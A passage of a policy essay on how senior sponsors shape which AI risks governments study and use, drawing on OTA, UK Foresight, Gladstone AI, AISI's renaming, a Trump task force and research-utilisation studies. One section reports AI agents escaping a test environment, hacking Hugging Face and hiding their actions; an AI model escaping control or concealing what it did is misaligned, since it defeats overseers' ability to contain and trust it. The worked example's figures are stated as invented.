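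An experiment would be better still. A government could randomly assign half of a batch of finished assessments to a briefing with a named senior official, who must then reply in writing. A year later, researchers would compare what had happened to all the reports in both halves, including those where the official skipped the briefing. This would test whether a guaranteed reader helps, and perhaps whether political cover does. It could not test the effect of a better question or better access, because a sponsor supplies those before the research starts.

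In the American city trials, departments dropped most of the changes they had helped to design, so a willing partner is clearly not enough. The trials did not test how much difference a committed mayor would have made.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, largely to avoid relying on the president's agencies for technical advice. The office operated for more than two decades, and its studies usually had a sponsor. The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior member from the other party or a majority of its members. The office's governing board could also start one, as could its director after consulting the board.

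The board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between Democrats and Republicans, and had to approve each major study. A chair who wanted a study to use against the other party therefore needed some of that party's members to approve it.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), explains how this arrangement affected what OTA wrote. A president's advisers serve one person and gain by being loyal, but OTA served hundreds of lawmakers who disagreed with each other, and any large group of them could threaten its budget. So it set out the advantages and drawbacks of each policy option and generally avoided recommendations. In Bimber's account, OTA developed this neutrality to survive, after early complaints that it was too close to Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chair.

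One of the better-known studies by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) shows how hard it is to separate the sponsor's influence from the report's. In 1983 the Reagan administration was planning to use lie detectors more widely on federal employees. Jack Brooks, the Democrat who chaired the House Government Operations Committee, asked OTA to review the science. OTA found that research had not established that the tests worked for security screening. The administration suspended the plan the following year, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from screening workers with lie detectors. But Brooks and many of his colleagues were already critics of the plan. The report gave them a much better argument, though they might have won without it.

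In the 1994 election Republicans won control of both houses of Congress, taking the House for the first time in forty years. They had promised to cut the cost of running Congress, and the Office of Technology Assessment was easy to cut. Amo Houghton, a Republican member of its board, led an attempt to save a smaller version, but Congress ended the office's funding and it closed in September 1995.

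Bimber argues that neutrality protected the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) from opponents but didn't win it strong supporters. Many lawmakers thought the office was useful, but few needed it. The Democratic chairs, who had requested many of its studies, also lost their committees in the 1994 election. Individual reports had sponsors, but nobody with enough power sponsored the office itself when it needed support.

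Some conservatives never accepted that the office was neutral. They objected especially to a 1984 paper for OTA in which the physicist Ashton Carter judged a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles too remote a prospect to guide policy. Reagan had made missile defence one of his main causes. If these critics were right, the balanced board had failed to keep politics out of OTA's work, and money was not the only reason for the closure.

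Richard Sclove made a different criticism in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010). Choosing which options to list and which effects to count involves value judgements, and he thought OTA's neutral style tended to hide them. Both criticisms can be true even if Bimber was right about the office's motives, since an office can try to be neutral and fail.

Because OTA made no recommendations, lawmakers from either party could safely cite its reports, which probably widened their readership. But it also meant that nobody who made an unpopular decision could defend it by saying that OTA had recommended it.

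### The UK's Foresight projects

Since 2002, large projects in Britain's Foresight programme have normally had a sponsoring minister from the department most concerned, though no law requires it. The Government Office for Science runs the programme under the government's chief scientific adviser, and its projects look decades ahead at subjects such as flooding and obesity.

Senior sponsorship works most simply when the sponsor is also the risk owner. A minister from the environment department sponsored *Future Flooding* (2004), which estimated how much flood damage could grow by the 2080s. The same department was responsible for flood defence in England, and it drew on the project in the national strategy it published the next year. The report was only one influence, since severe floods in 2000 had already put the department under pressure to plan further ahead.

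A health minister sponsored the 2007 obesity project, and a national strategy followed within months. But many of the causes the project described lay outside the health department's control, such as what food companies sold and how planners laid out towns. AI risks look more like obesity than flooding in this respect. A minister for technology can sponsor a report on AI and biological weapons, but other departments control laboratory safety and border checks, and their officials may feel that nobody consulted them.

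### Gladstone AI and the State Department

The best-documented American example of this problem began with two researchers looking for a sponsor. In 2021 Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run a small company called Gladstone AI, started briefing US officials on AI risks. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many officials at the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said they were another team or department's responsibility. Late that year the brothers found an office that was responsible, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with threats such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

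In October 2022, after briefings from Gladstone, the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the list of risks it monitored. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract, and the department commissioned the report in November, the month ChatGPT came out. Three authors worked on it for more than a year and spoke to over 200 people, including government employees, outside experts and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They delivered the 247-page report on February 26, 2024.

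The report went far beyond the bureau's monitoring list. It covered the use of AI as a weapon and the possibility of advanced systems escaping human control, which in the worst case could be an "extinction-level threat". It recommended that Congress ban training AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power, and that a new federal agency set the limit. Developers of the most advanced models would need permission to train and release new ones above a lower limit. The report also recommended that the government urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, with jail as a possible penalty.

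There is no public evidence that the State Department did anything with the report. It did not answer TIME's requests for comment on the recommendations, or say what it had decided about monitoring AI. The report's first page carried a disclaimer that the recommendations did not reflect the views of the department or the government. Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the report's proposed limit on training. Federal policy at the time required more transparency from developers above a computing threshold but let them cross it.

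The bureau may have added AI to its list. The report would then have done what the bureau ordered it for, and hardly anyone outside would know. But the report's main proposals needed action from Congress, which had not asked for them, and from an agency that did not exist. The bureau had set the question and perhaps read the report, but it had no power to make lawmakers interested or to protect anyone who took up such drastic ideas.

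The report might have had a better chance of being used if it had kept to the bureau's own question. Its authors may reasonably have thought a monitoring list was a poor response to the danger they saw. One of them, Mark Beall, had left Gladstone before the report came out, and on the day it was published he launched a political fundraising group to campaign for AI safety laws.

The case also complicates the objection that sponsors choose subjects on which they already mean to act, because Gladstone's own briefings helped create the bureau's demand for the report. Gladstone had a commercial interest too, since it trains officials in AI and parts of the report recommended heavy investment in such training. Evaluators should therefore consider who had been talking to the sponsor as well as what the sponsor intended.

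### The prime minister's AI Taskforce

Gladstone's sponsor was a bureau inside one department. In July 2026 Andy Burnham put responsibility for AI much closer to the top of the British government by creating an AI Taskforce chaired by Patrick Vallance. As the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, Vallance ran the office behind Foresight.

The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) says that Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the Taskforce and attends Cabinet. The Taskforce belongs to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also took over responsibility for AISI. The government compares the Taskforce to the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which had its own powers and was clearly accountable to the prime minister.

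AISI should find it easier to get someone senior to read its work under this arrangement, as Burnham's quick use of its letter suggests. But the Taskforce's stated job is to raise growth, improve public services and spread the use of AI across the public sector, and the announcement does not specifically include commissioning risk assessments in its work. The comparison with vaccines is also imperfect, because almost everyone in government wanted vaccines quickly, while a risk assessment may give ministers a reason to slow down.

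A finding that helps hospitals use AI safely would fit the Taskforce's plans very well, so its adoption would be weak evidence that having a sponsor helps. It would be much stronger evidence if AISI reported that an AI system was too unreliable for a service the Taskforce was about to launch, and the launch stopped.

### President Trump's request to his science advisers

The American government has commissioned a risk report outright. President Trump's AI task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on October 15, 2026. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it adopted its charter that day and agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report is to evaluate AI risk in three areas:

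- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those that can do both good and harm
- "model control and accountability"

Adopting the charter also gave the task force 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. A report that arrives after that may be too late for the decisions it is supposed to inform.

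It is unclear who the sponsor is. In its announcement, the task force says it commissioned the report, but the White House told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that Trump did. The difference matters because a president can order agencies to act on a finding, while the task force has no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", so one of the advisers' readers could easily want the report while another does not.

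Trump appointed the council's first members only in March 2026. Its general job is to advise the president and recommend ways to strengthen American leadership in science and technology, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). For this report, it may get good access to the AI companies, because the task force has said it will engage with the developers of the most advanced models. It can expect less from the government's own testers, because CAISSI has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

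In early November the White House was still saying only that the report had been commissioned. Meanwhile, the task force has started on some of the same questions. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, but that Michael, a defence undersecretary, would build a system for AI companies to warn the government about hacks and other failures. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November 12 he was describing progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The group also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats expires in December, well before the task force's deadline.

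If the advisers recommend a reporting system in February and the government sets one up in March, the report will look influential, even though Michael began the work in October. The task force has announced much less about its plans for biosecurity and model control. If it adopts a specific proposal from those chapters, especially one that the AI companies or a faction of the Cabinet opposed, the advisers will have a stronger claim to have changed the decision.

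## Whether needing a sponsor skews which risks get studied

If governments mostly use assessments that senior people asked for, researchers have good reason to study whatever those people ask about. Some dangers may then get several studies and others none, largely regardless of how serious they are. Sponsors seem to shape what governments study, but the neglected risks aren't always the ones critics expect.

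The argument runs as follows:

- A government study of a risk needs a senior sponsor.
- Sponsors favour risks that fall within their remit, could cause trouble during their term of office, and suit their other interests.
- Some serious risks fit none of these.
- Governments therefore leave those risks unstudied.

This conclusion is too strong, because sponsors who favour some risks may still occasionally pay for a study of another, and universities, companies and charities study AI dangers without needing a minister's support. A more defensible conclusion is that risks with no natural sponsor get less government study than their seriousness justifies. That would still matter, because government testers can often examine models that outside researchers can't, and can combine the results with secret intelligence.

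It is also unclear what "needs" means. Without a sponsor, a study may never begin, or it may be finished but go unread in government. Independent funding can solve only the first problem.

### A worked example

Suppose a country faces four AI risks, each with a seriousness score that combines how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. All the numbers below are invented.

| Risk | Seriousness | Chance of finding a sponsor | Seriousness × chance |
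|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted bank fraud | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Help with biological weapons | 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Many firms' AI systems failing at once | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Slow loss of the skills needed to work without AI | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 16 | | 6.9 |

The finance ministry wants to know about bank fraud, and the defence ministry about weapons. A simultaneous failure would hit hospitals, banks and power companies, so each ministry can regard it as mostly someone else's problem. The loss of skills might take twenty years.

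The share of seriousness-weighted risk that the government can expect to study is:

coverage = total of (seriousness × chance) ÷ total seriousness = 6.9 ÷ 16 = 43%

If a law guaranteed a study of simultaneous failures, that risk would contribute 5 instead of 1, and coverage would rise to 10.9 ÷ 16, or 68%. Guaranteeing a study of bank fraud would raise it only to 45%, because somebody would probably have paid for that study anyway.

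But most of the shortfall in this example comes from a shortage of sponsors rather than their preferences. If sponsors had no preferences, and every subject had the current average chance of finding a sponsor (47.5%), coverage would also be 47.5%, only about four points higher than it is. Much of the jump to 68% likewise comes from paying for more research. If the money had to come from the other three subjects, with their chances cut in proportion to keep the expected number of studies the same, coverage would reach only 51%.

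The seriousness scores are the weakest part of the calculation. Somebody has to choose them, and experts disagree widely about AI risks. The scores also ignore whether a study could help. It may be sensible not to study a serious risk if researchers can't learn much about it, or if nobody could act on what they learned.

### Undone science

Sociologists have looked for similar gaps in other fields. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the title's term for research that is unfunded, unfinished or ignored, but that campaigners and other civil society groups think could have broad benefits. Their explanation closely resembles the argument about sponsors. They argue that elites set the agenda for public and private funders, and that research is expensive, so the studies that get done tend to follow the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. They stress that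 this is "only a tendency", since funders differ, elites disagree, and scientists can do some work without outside money.

One of their four cases concerns chemicals that contain chlorine. Regulators in the United States and Canada assessed these one at a time and restricted those they could show were harmful. Environmental groups and an official advisory body for the Great Lakes replied that there were thousands, too many to test individually. They wanted the whole class treated as suspect, and they wanted industry to develop alternatives systematically. Industry had little reason to do so, and the regulators' method never required it.

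In another case, residents near oil refineries and chemical plants collected air samples in cheap devices called buckets. A bucket takes in air for a few minutes, so residents could record peak pollution after an accident or a flare. Official monitors usually measured a 24-hour average every sixth day. Regulators accepted the residents' laboratory method but rejected their comparisons with legal limits, which applied to averages over longer periods. Whether short peaks made people ill remained largely unknown.

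Both cases suggest that a sponsor can skew research without refusing to study a subject. AI testers usually examine one model at a time, much as the regulators did with chemicals. A government could test every major model and still learn little about what happens when thousands of copies of different models trade, negotiate or share software.

Campaigners can also stop research. Some of the 41 researchers interviewed at prestigious American universities said they had avoided some research because of pressure from outside groups. One refused to experiment on primates for fear of animal rights activists. Others said it was politically taboo to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation. So even if officials no longer chose research topics, the choice would still be subject to pressure.

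The evidence doesn't show how often serious risks go unstudied. Frickel and colleagues chose cases where somebody had already noticed a gap, and three of the four concerned health and the environment. They say they can't settle whether the pattern holds across science. Their definition of undone science also requires a group that wants the research, so a danger without campaigners wouldn't count, even though it might be the most neglected of all.

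Such gaps can close when a neglected subject gains organised supporters. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* gives the example of rare diseases, which medical and pharmaceutical researchers long neglected until patients' associations drew attention to them.

### Risks that no department owns

National risk registers are a good place to look for neglected risks, because they are supposed to cover every major danger. In Britain, the Cabinet Office coordinates the work, but each risk normally has a lead department that assesses and plans for it. The environment department, for example, has a clear duty to describe a bad flood. This arrangement works less well for a danger that spreads across several departments or doesn't obviously belong to any of them.

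The method also favours sudden events. For the 2023 register, officials described a reasonable worst case for each acute risk, then estimated its chance of happening within two years for deliberate attacks or five years for accidents and natural hazards. AI, as a chronic risk, got a short description and no such estimate. This fits the argument about sponsors quite well, but it may also be because nobody knew how to put a reliable five-year probability on most AI harms, and an invented one could have misled planners.

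Responsibility for a risk can also be split among many agencies. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI and none devoted to it. Each may study its own part while nobody studies failures that would hit several sectors at once. Gladstone AI met the same problem in the United States, where officials told it that its warnings were another team's responsibility.

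### From safety to security in Britain

We can see what a sponsor removed from the British AI institute's work. Rishi Sunak's government launched it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, promising to examine everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humans losing control of AI. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed it the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release for the change, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

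The institute would concentrate on AI's use in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. Each of these subjects has a strong department or agency behind it. Bias has no comparable sponsor because it spans hiring, policing, health care and welfare.

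Politics probably mattered as well. Kyle presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and the government announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release. A few days earlier in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had warned governments against being too risk-averse about AI. Kyle "struck a very similar note", according to Fortune (2025).

It is less clear how much research the institute gave up. Kyle said its work would not change, and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the new name mostly described its existing work. Kyle (2025) also wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was addressing bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme. Bias therefore still had a sponsor, but that programme supported the development of remedies rather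 than measuring bias in the newest models. The institute was unusually well placed to measure that bias because companies let it test models before release.

The boundary has not been strict either. The AI Security Institute has since run large experiments on how AI models persuade people, a subject as relevant to politics as to crime or weapons. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, still complained that the change had muddled "two distinct concepts". He wanted a definition of safety that included financial and societal harm.

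The danger of losing control of AI stayed within the institute's scope. In his letter, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that the country must not ignore this. A minister who cared only about the next few years would more likely have dropped this speculative danger and kept bias, which could already affect voters. In this case, the departments' remits and the government's interests explain the choice better than the minister's term of office does.

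### A similar change in the United States

The US centre's remit changed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department dropped "Safety" from its name. The department directed the centre towards "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Reflecting the administration's wider interests, it also told the centre to look for security weaknesses and malign influence in foreign AI systems, and to help guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

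Strictly limiting research to demonstrable risks would rule out work on dangers nobody has studied yet, because a risk has to be studied before anyone can demonstrate it. Research would continue to focus on dangers that already had good evidence, often because an earlier sponsor had paid for that evidence.

Later in 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which measured, among other things, how often the models repeated misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Government testers evidently still studied political slant in a model's answers when it suited their sponsor's concerns.

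Both changes took place within four months, under governments less than a year old, and British ministers were watching Washington closely. So they are better seen as two results of the same political mood than as independent evidence for the argument. But they do show how quickly a sponsor can redirect a testing body whose scope is not fixed in law.

### A committee that chooses its own subjects

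The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House of the British Parliament, doesn't need a minister to ask for its reports. In July 2025, five months after the institute changed its name, the committee began an inquiry into whether existing law protected people's rights against AI. It published the resulting report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, on September 14, 2026.

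The committee concentrated on equality, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when a system harms them. It heard about software that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and about systems that flagged workers for discipline without good reason. The institute had stopped focusing on much the same kinds of harm. Members thought their committee was well placed to consider these harms because its remit crosses departmental boundaries.

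Half of the committee's members belonged to the governing Labour Party, but the committee was still willing to embarrass ministers. It called for a dedicated AI law and an independent regulator, more than two years after the government had first promised legislation on the most powerful models. It also wanted to prohibit the development of very powerful systems that risked causing widespread harm, including by evading human control. In total, it made 20 recommendations and reached 39 conclusions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

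The committee's subject still had to concern human rights in the UK, so a danger that mainly threatened, say, the stability of banks would have been an awkward fit. The committee also had fewer ways to get evidence than a testing institute. It received more than 70 written submissions, held ten oral sessions, and questioned Microsoft, Meta and Google, but it could not test a company's unreleased model. The AI Security Institute sometimes can, though only because companies agree, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out.

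The comparison gives the argument some support, because a body free to choose its own subjects picked one that a minister had moved out of his institute's scope. But that body could not replace the research the institute might have done.

### Should ministers choose?

A defender of the present system can reply that elected politicians should set priorities, because research money is limited and voters can remove a government that chooses badly but not a panel of scientists. Experts have interests too. Laboratories like to study what they are good at, and Gladstone was selling training. The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a related view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), writing that decisions about which risks to accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

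This is a good reason to let ministers decide which risks the country should accept, but a weaker reason to let them decide which risks anyone measures. If nobody in government finds out how large a danger is, voters can't judge whether the government was right to accept it. Openness reduces this problem by giving opponents something to criticise, as Kyle did when he announced what his institute would no longer focus on and told a committee chair where the work had gone. Opponents have nothing to criticise if an official quietly leaves a subject out of an assessment's terms of reference.

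Another reply is that guaranteeing a study without a sponsor achieves little, because no one would read it. In the worked example, if officials used half of the studies that have a sponsor and a tenth of those that don't, the government would study and use findings on about 22% of the seriousness-weighted risk before the guarantee. Guaranteeing a study of simultaneous failures would raise this to about 24%, a gain of two and a half points instead of twenty-five.

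The reply is nearly right on these assumptions, but the calculation includes only the use made of a study soon after it is finished. A study that nobody read at the time can still supply evidence when a minister becomes interested years later, and by then it may be too late to start the research from scratch.

Sponsors can also be selective about what they use from a finished assessment. The International AI Safety Report covers a wide range of dangers, and Kyle cited it on loss of control. But in October 2025, according to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness told the human rights committee that the government had announced no plans to address the "broad range of current AI risks" in the report. The witness was criticising the government and may have given it too little credit. If the criticism was fair, commissioning broader assessments won't fully solve the problem, because ministers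 can take up the chapters that interest them and leave the rest.

### Loss of control finds sponsors

People who worry about neglected risks have often used loss of control as their main example. Many officials thought it sounded like science fiction, and no department had been set up to deal with it, but by the end of 2026 it had several powerful sponsors.

Events helped draw political attention to the danger of AI agents escaping control. Rough describes how AI agents from an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation in the summer of 2026 and reached the internet. They hacked into Hugging Face, a machine learning company, and tried to hide what they had done. The British government then announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In October, President Trump's task force included "model control and accountability" in the request to his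 science advisers. In November, the Commons business committee called for controls on how companies train and contain models before release, and for a power to halt their use. Andy Burnham soon quoted the AISI letter on the same danger.

This is strong evidence against the claim that governments will ignore a serious risk because it is in nobody's remit. Ministers can change remits, and a frightening incident gives them a reason to. The same evidence also counts against a simple version of the term-of-office point, because some of the harms these sponsors worry about may be far off.

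But most of the sponsors arrived after something had gone wrong. A danger that first causes a small, visible accident can gain a sponsor this way, but one that builds up without an accident, like the loss of skills in the example, may not. The same is true of a danger whose first accident is a catastrophe. The British institute was already studying how to keep AI under control before that summer. Without that work, the new sponsors would have had much less research to draw on.

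### A study required by law

Lawmakers can order a study before an incident occurs. The US Congress did this with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on December 23, 2022. An article in Breaking Defense argued that federal agencies had previously handled global catastrophic risks separately, with different priorities and resources, and that nobody had ever done a comprehensive government-wide assessment.

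The U.S. Code requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to coordinate the assessment with senior officials across the government. They must give Congress expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years and a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones. The first report was due within a year, and another is due every ten years. The law lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies".

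The law itself had a sponsor, Republican Senator Rob Portman, who left office less than two weeks after it passed. The study was still required after he left, which is the main advantage of requiring a study by law. The requirement also covered dangers that few politicians would choose to spend money on, such as volcanic supereruptions. RAND, the research organisation that did the study for the Department of Homeland Security, estimated that one happens about every 15,000 years.

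The study still came out some ten months late, around the start of November 2024, according to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). The department also kept some control over the study's scope. Officials asked RAND to focus on six threats and interpreted "emerging technologies" to include AI, which the law's list does not name.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) says that AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, disrupt critical infrastructure, and possibly leave humans without power over their own future. But it calls the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and reports little evidence or rigorous modelling for estimating it. By contrast, it uses evidence from craters and telescopes to estimate that an asteroid about 300 metres wide hits the Earth roughly every 100,000 years.

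They recommended that governments write plans for the dangers with adequate evidence and fund research to reduce uncertainty about the others. This is reasonable advice, but it left AI with the weaker of the two responses. A statute requiring a chapter on a risk can't supply evidence that doesn't exist, although the chapter may help Congress see what research to fund.

The AI findings also fit poorly with the decision the law called for. The law required agencies to add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to their emergency plans, covering needs such as essential supplies and public warnings. For most of the other threats, Willis and colleagues could suggest ways to improve response and recovery, such as stockpiling food or preparing evacuations. For AI they entered "not applicable", because how a catastrophe might happen was too uncertain. Their other suggestions for AI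 included overseeing high-risk uses and pausing development until safety protocols existed, which FEMA has no power to order.

The Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026) reports that President Trump called for FEMA's dissolution in its current form on the fourth day of his second term, about three months after RAND published the assessment. No clear public evidence shows that the assessment changed a decision about AI. The thin evidence, the mismatch with emergency planning and the change of president could each explain this, so it would be unfair to blame only the lack of a sponsor.

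The timetable is also a problem for AI. The next report is due in December 2033, so Congress could be relying on a 2024 assessment long after the technology it describes has disappeared. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes, whose danger hardly changes in that time. A law could set a shorter interval for AI, or require an update whenever government testers find a major new ability.

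### Free programmes and reserved budgets

A permanent body that chooses its own subjects can react faster. The Dutch government founded the Rathenau Instituut in The Hague in 1986 to study how technology affects society. The institute gets most of its money from the education ministry but sets its own programme, so its researchers can study a danger before any politician asks about it and drop a subject that no longer deserves the effort.

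With such freedom, the choice of risks reflects the interests and blind spots of the institute's board and staff instead of those of ministers. It doesn't give them access to secret intelligence or unreleased models, and the institute still needs someone to fund it. The Office of Technology Assessment could start some studies without a committee's request, but Congress still ended its funding.

A government could instead reserve part of an existing testing body's budget, perhaps a tenth, for risks that no department has asked about. The researchers would keep their access to companies, and ministers would still direct the other nine-tenths. To choose the subjects, they could rank each risk by how much a guaranteed study would add:

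value of a guaranteed study = seriousness × (1 − chance of finding a sponsor)

In the worked example this gives 4.0 for simultaneous failures, 3.6 for the loss of skills, 1.2 for biological weapons and 0.3 for bank fraud. Ranking by seriousness alone would put biological weapons level with the loss of skills, even though a sponsor will probably pay for the weapons study anyway. Departments might keep quiet about studies they want so that the reserve pays for them. Publishing the scores and the reasons for them would make this easier to spot and let critics challenge the experts' judgement of what is serious.

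The reserve would work much better if a named official also agreed to read each study. Suppose this raised the chance that the unsponsored study of simultaneous failures would be used from 10% to 30%. The share of risk on which the government has findings and uses them would then rise from 24% to 29%. Spending the same effort on a second guaranteed study, of the loss of skills, would add only about two percentage points if nobody had agreed to read it.

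## Independence, closeness to decision-makers and trust in the findings

An official who receives an assessment has to decide whether to believe it and whether it is useful. Assessors who work closely with ministers usually know better what would be useful, but people outside the government may then trust their findings less, sometimes with good reason. This trade-off became pressing in 2026, when the British and American testing bodies both moved closer to their heads of government.

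### Is it true, and is it useful?

Carol Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas interviewed 155 decision-makers in American mental health services for *Truth Tests and Utility Tests* (1980), a study of how officials judge research. Each read summaries of two real studies from a set of 50, rated them on a list of characteristics, and said how useful the studies would be. Weiss and Bucuvalas then worked out which characteristics went with high usefulness ratings.

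The officials seemed to apply two tests to a study: a truth test of whether they could rely on it, and a utility test of whether it gave them any direction. A study could pass the truth test because its methods looked sound or because its results matched what the official already knew. It could pass the utility test by offering a practical step, or by challenging current policy and suggesting another way to see the problem. Officials rated studies that challenged existing policy as more useful, which suggests they wanted more than confirmation of their views.

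Sound methods mattered more when the results were unexpected. This is partly sensible, because a surprising result is more likely to be a mistake. But it also gives an official who dislikes a finding a respectable reason to reject it. In the invented hospital case, a ministry that already feared AI-assisted attacks might accept the nine-hour figure at once, while a sceptical one would ask how closely the test system resembled a real hospital's.

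Researchers and officials may disagree less about the quality of research than researchers think. Weiss and Weiss (1981), in *Social scientists and decision makers*, compared 155 decision-makers with 100 social scientists and found that the two groups judged research in much the same ways, although the social scientists had expected them to differ.

These studies measured what people said about summaries, with no budget or minister involved. Staff in American cities could recall the results of their own trials years later but mostly hadn't used them, so a finding can pass both tests without anyone acting on it.

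### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

The official who ordered an AI risk assessment will read it, but so will the companies whose models it criticises, opposition politicians and the people who would have to follow a new rule.

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, looked at why some scientific advice influences action when so much of it doesn't. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, and related work by Cash, Clark and Alcock covers El Niño forecasts, North Atlantic fisheries, farm research and American water management. They concluded that advice is more likely to be effective when institutions raise three qualities together. *From regional climate models to usable information* defines them roughly as follows:

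- Information is credible if it meets accepted scientific standards.
- It is relevant (Cash and colleagues say "salient") if it helps people with the decisions they face.
- It is legitimate if the people who produced it were fair and considered the interests of those affected.

Weiss and Bucuvalas's tests roughly cover credibility and relevance. Legitimacy also matters, because a rule needs the cooperation of people who did not ask for it. A hospital might accept that the nine-hour figure is accurate and still resent a three-day limit if nobody asked its engineers how they could update a scanner that is in use all day.

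Raising one quality can lower another, as the hospital case shows.

| To raise | The researchers could | But this might reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Spend three months on outside review | Relevance, if the ministry finishes its rule first |
| Relevance | Let the ministry choose the questions | Credibility, if critics suspect it chose questions with convenient answers |
| Legitimacy | Give hospitals and software firms seats on the panel | Credibility, if a firm weakens the finding about its own product |

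Accuracy and acceptance do not always conflict. For example, if a hospital engineer on the panel noticed that the testers had copied the system wrongly, correcting the mistake would make the report more accurate and easier for hospitals to accept.

An assessment probably needs enough of each quality, so a lot of one can't make up for a lack of another. When people reject a technical team's findings, the team's instinct is to run more tests, but this will not help much if people object that nobody consulted the hospitals.

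The framework explains failures better than it predicts them. People who like a conclusion tend to think the process was fair, so legitimacy can be a result of acceptance as well as a cause. Most of the cases concerned farming and the environment, where thousands of people have to change what they do, but a president can restrict an AI model based on a secret briefing that nobody else considers legitimate.

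### How close should assessors be?

The best-known argument about closeness comes from intelligence analysis. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, was a senior figure in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, America's wartime intelligence agency. After the war, the State Department took over the branch of 1,500 people and spread its researchers among its policy offices, where they worked directly for the officials in charge. Kent resigned in 1946 and explained his objections in a 1949 book.

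According to Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Kent thought officials would give analysts trivial questions or use them as extra staff. He believed good management could partly prevent this, but he saw no cure for the tendency of analysis to drift towards what the boss wanted to hear.

But Kent thought too much distance was the greater danger. Analysts who don't know what a policymaker is trying to decide will answer questions nobody asked, and he called intelligence that people ignore "useless". He warned that putting analysts under policymakers' control might be "too heroic a cure for both disease and patient", and recommended keeping them in a separate organisation while using every available means to keep the two sides in contact.

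The political scientist Willmoore Kendall argued in a review of Kent's book that Kent had misunderstood the analyst's job. Kent's analysts would supply facts to mid-level planners, whereas Kendall wanted them to help elected leaders get results. He also objected to treating the future as settled. A forecast that Charles de Gaulle would take power in France in six months would give a president little to act on. Kendall wanted analysts to identify the factors that would determine whether de Gaulle took power, and which of them outsiders could influence.

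The distinction is useful for AI. "A freely downloadable model will match this one within six months" is the kind of forecast Kendall disliked. A minister can do more with a finding that the six-month gap depends on how well companies protect their models, and that the harm depends on how quickly hospitals install fixes. But to write that finding, the testers have to judge the government's own policies, and that is where they would be most tempted to please the government.

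Kent returned to the subject in lectures in the early 1970s. By then he had spent 17 years at the CIA and had seen both problems. In *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, Davis reconstructs the lectures from Kent's pencilled notes.

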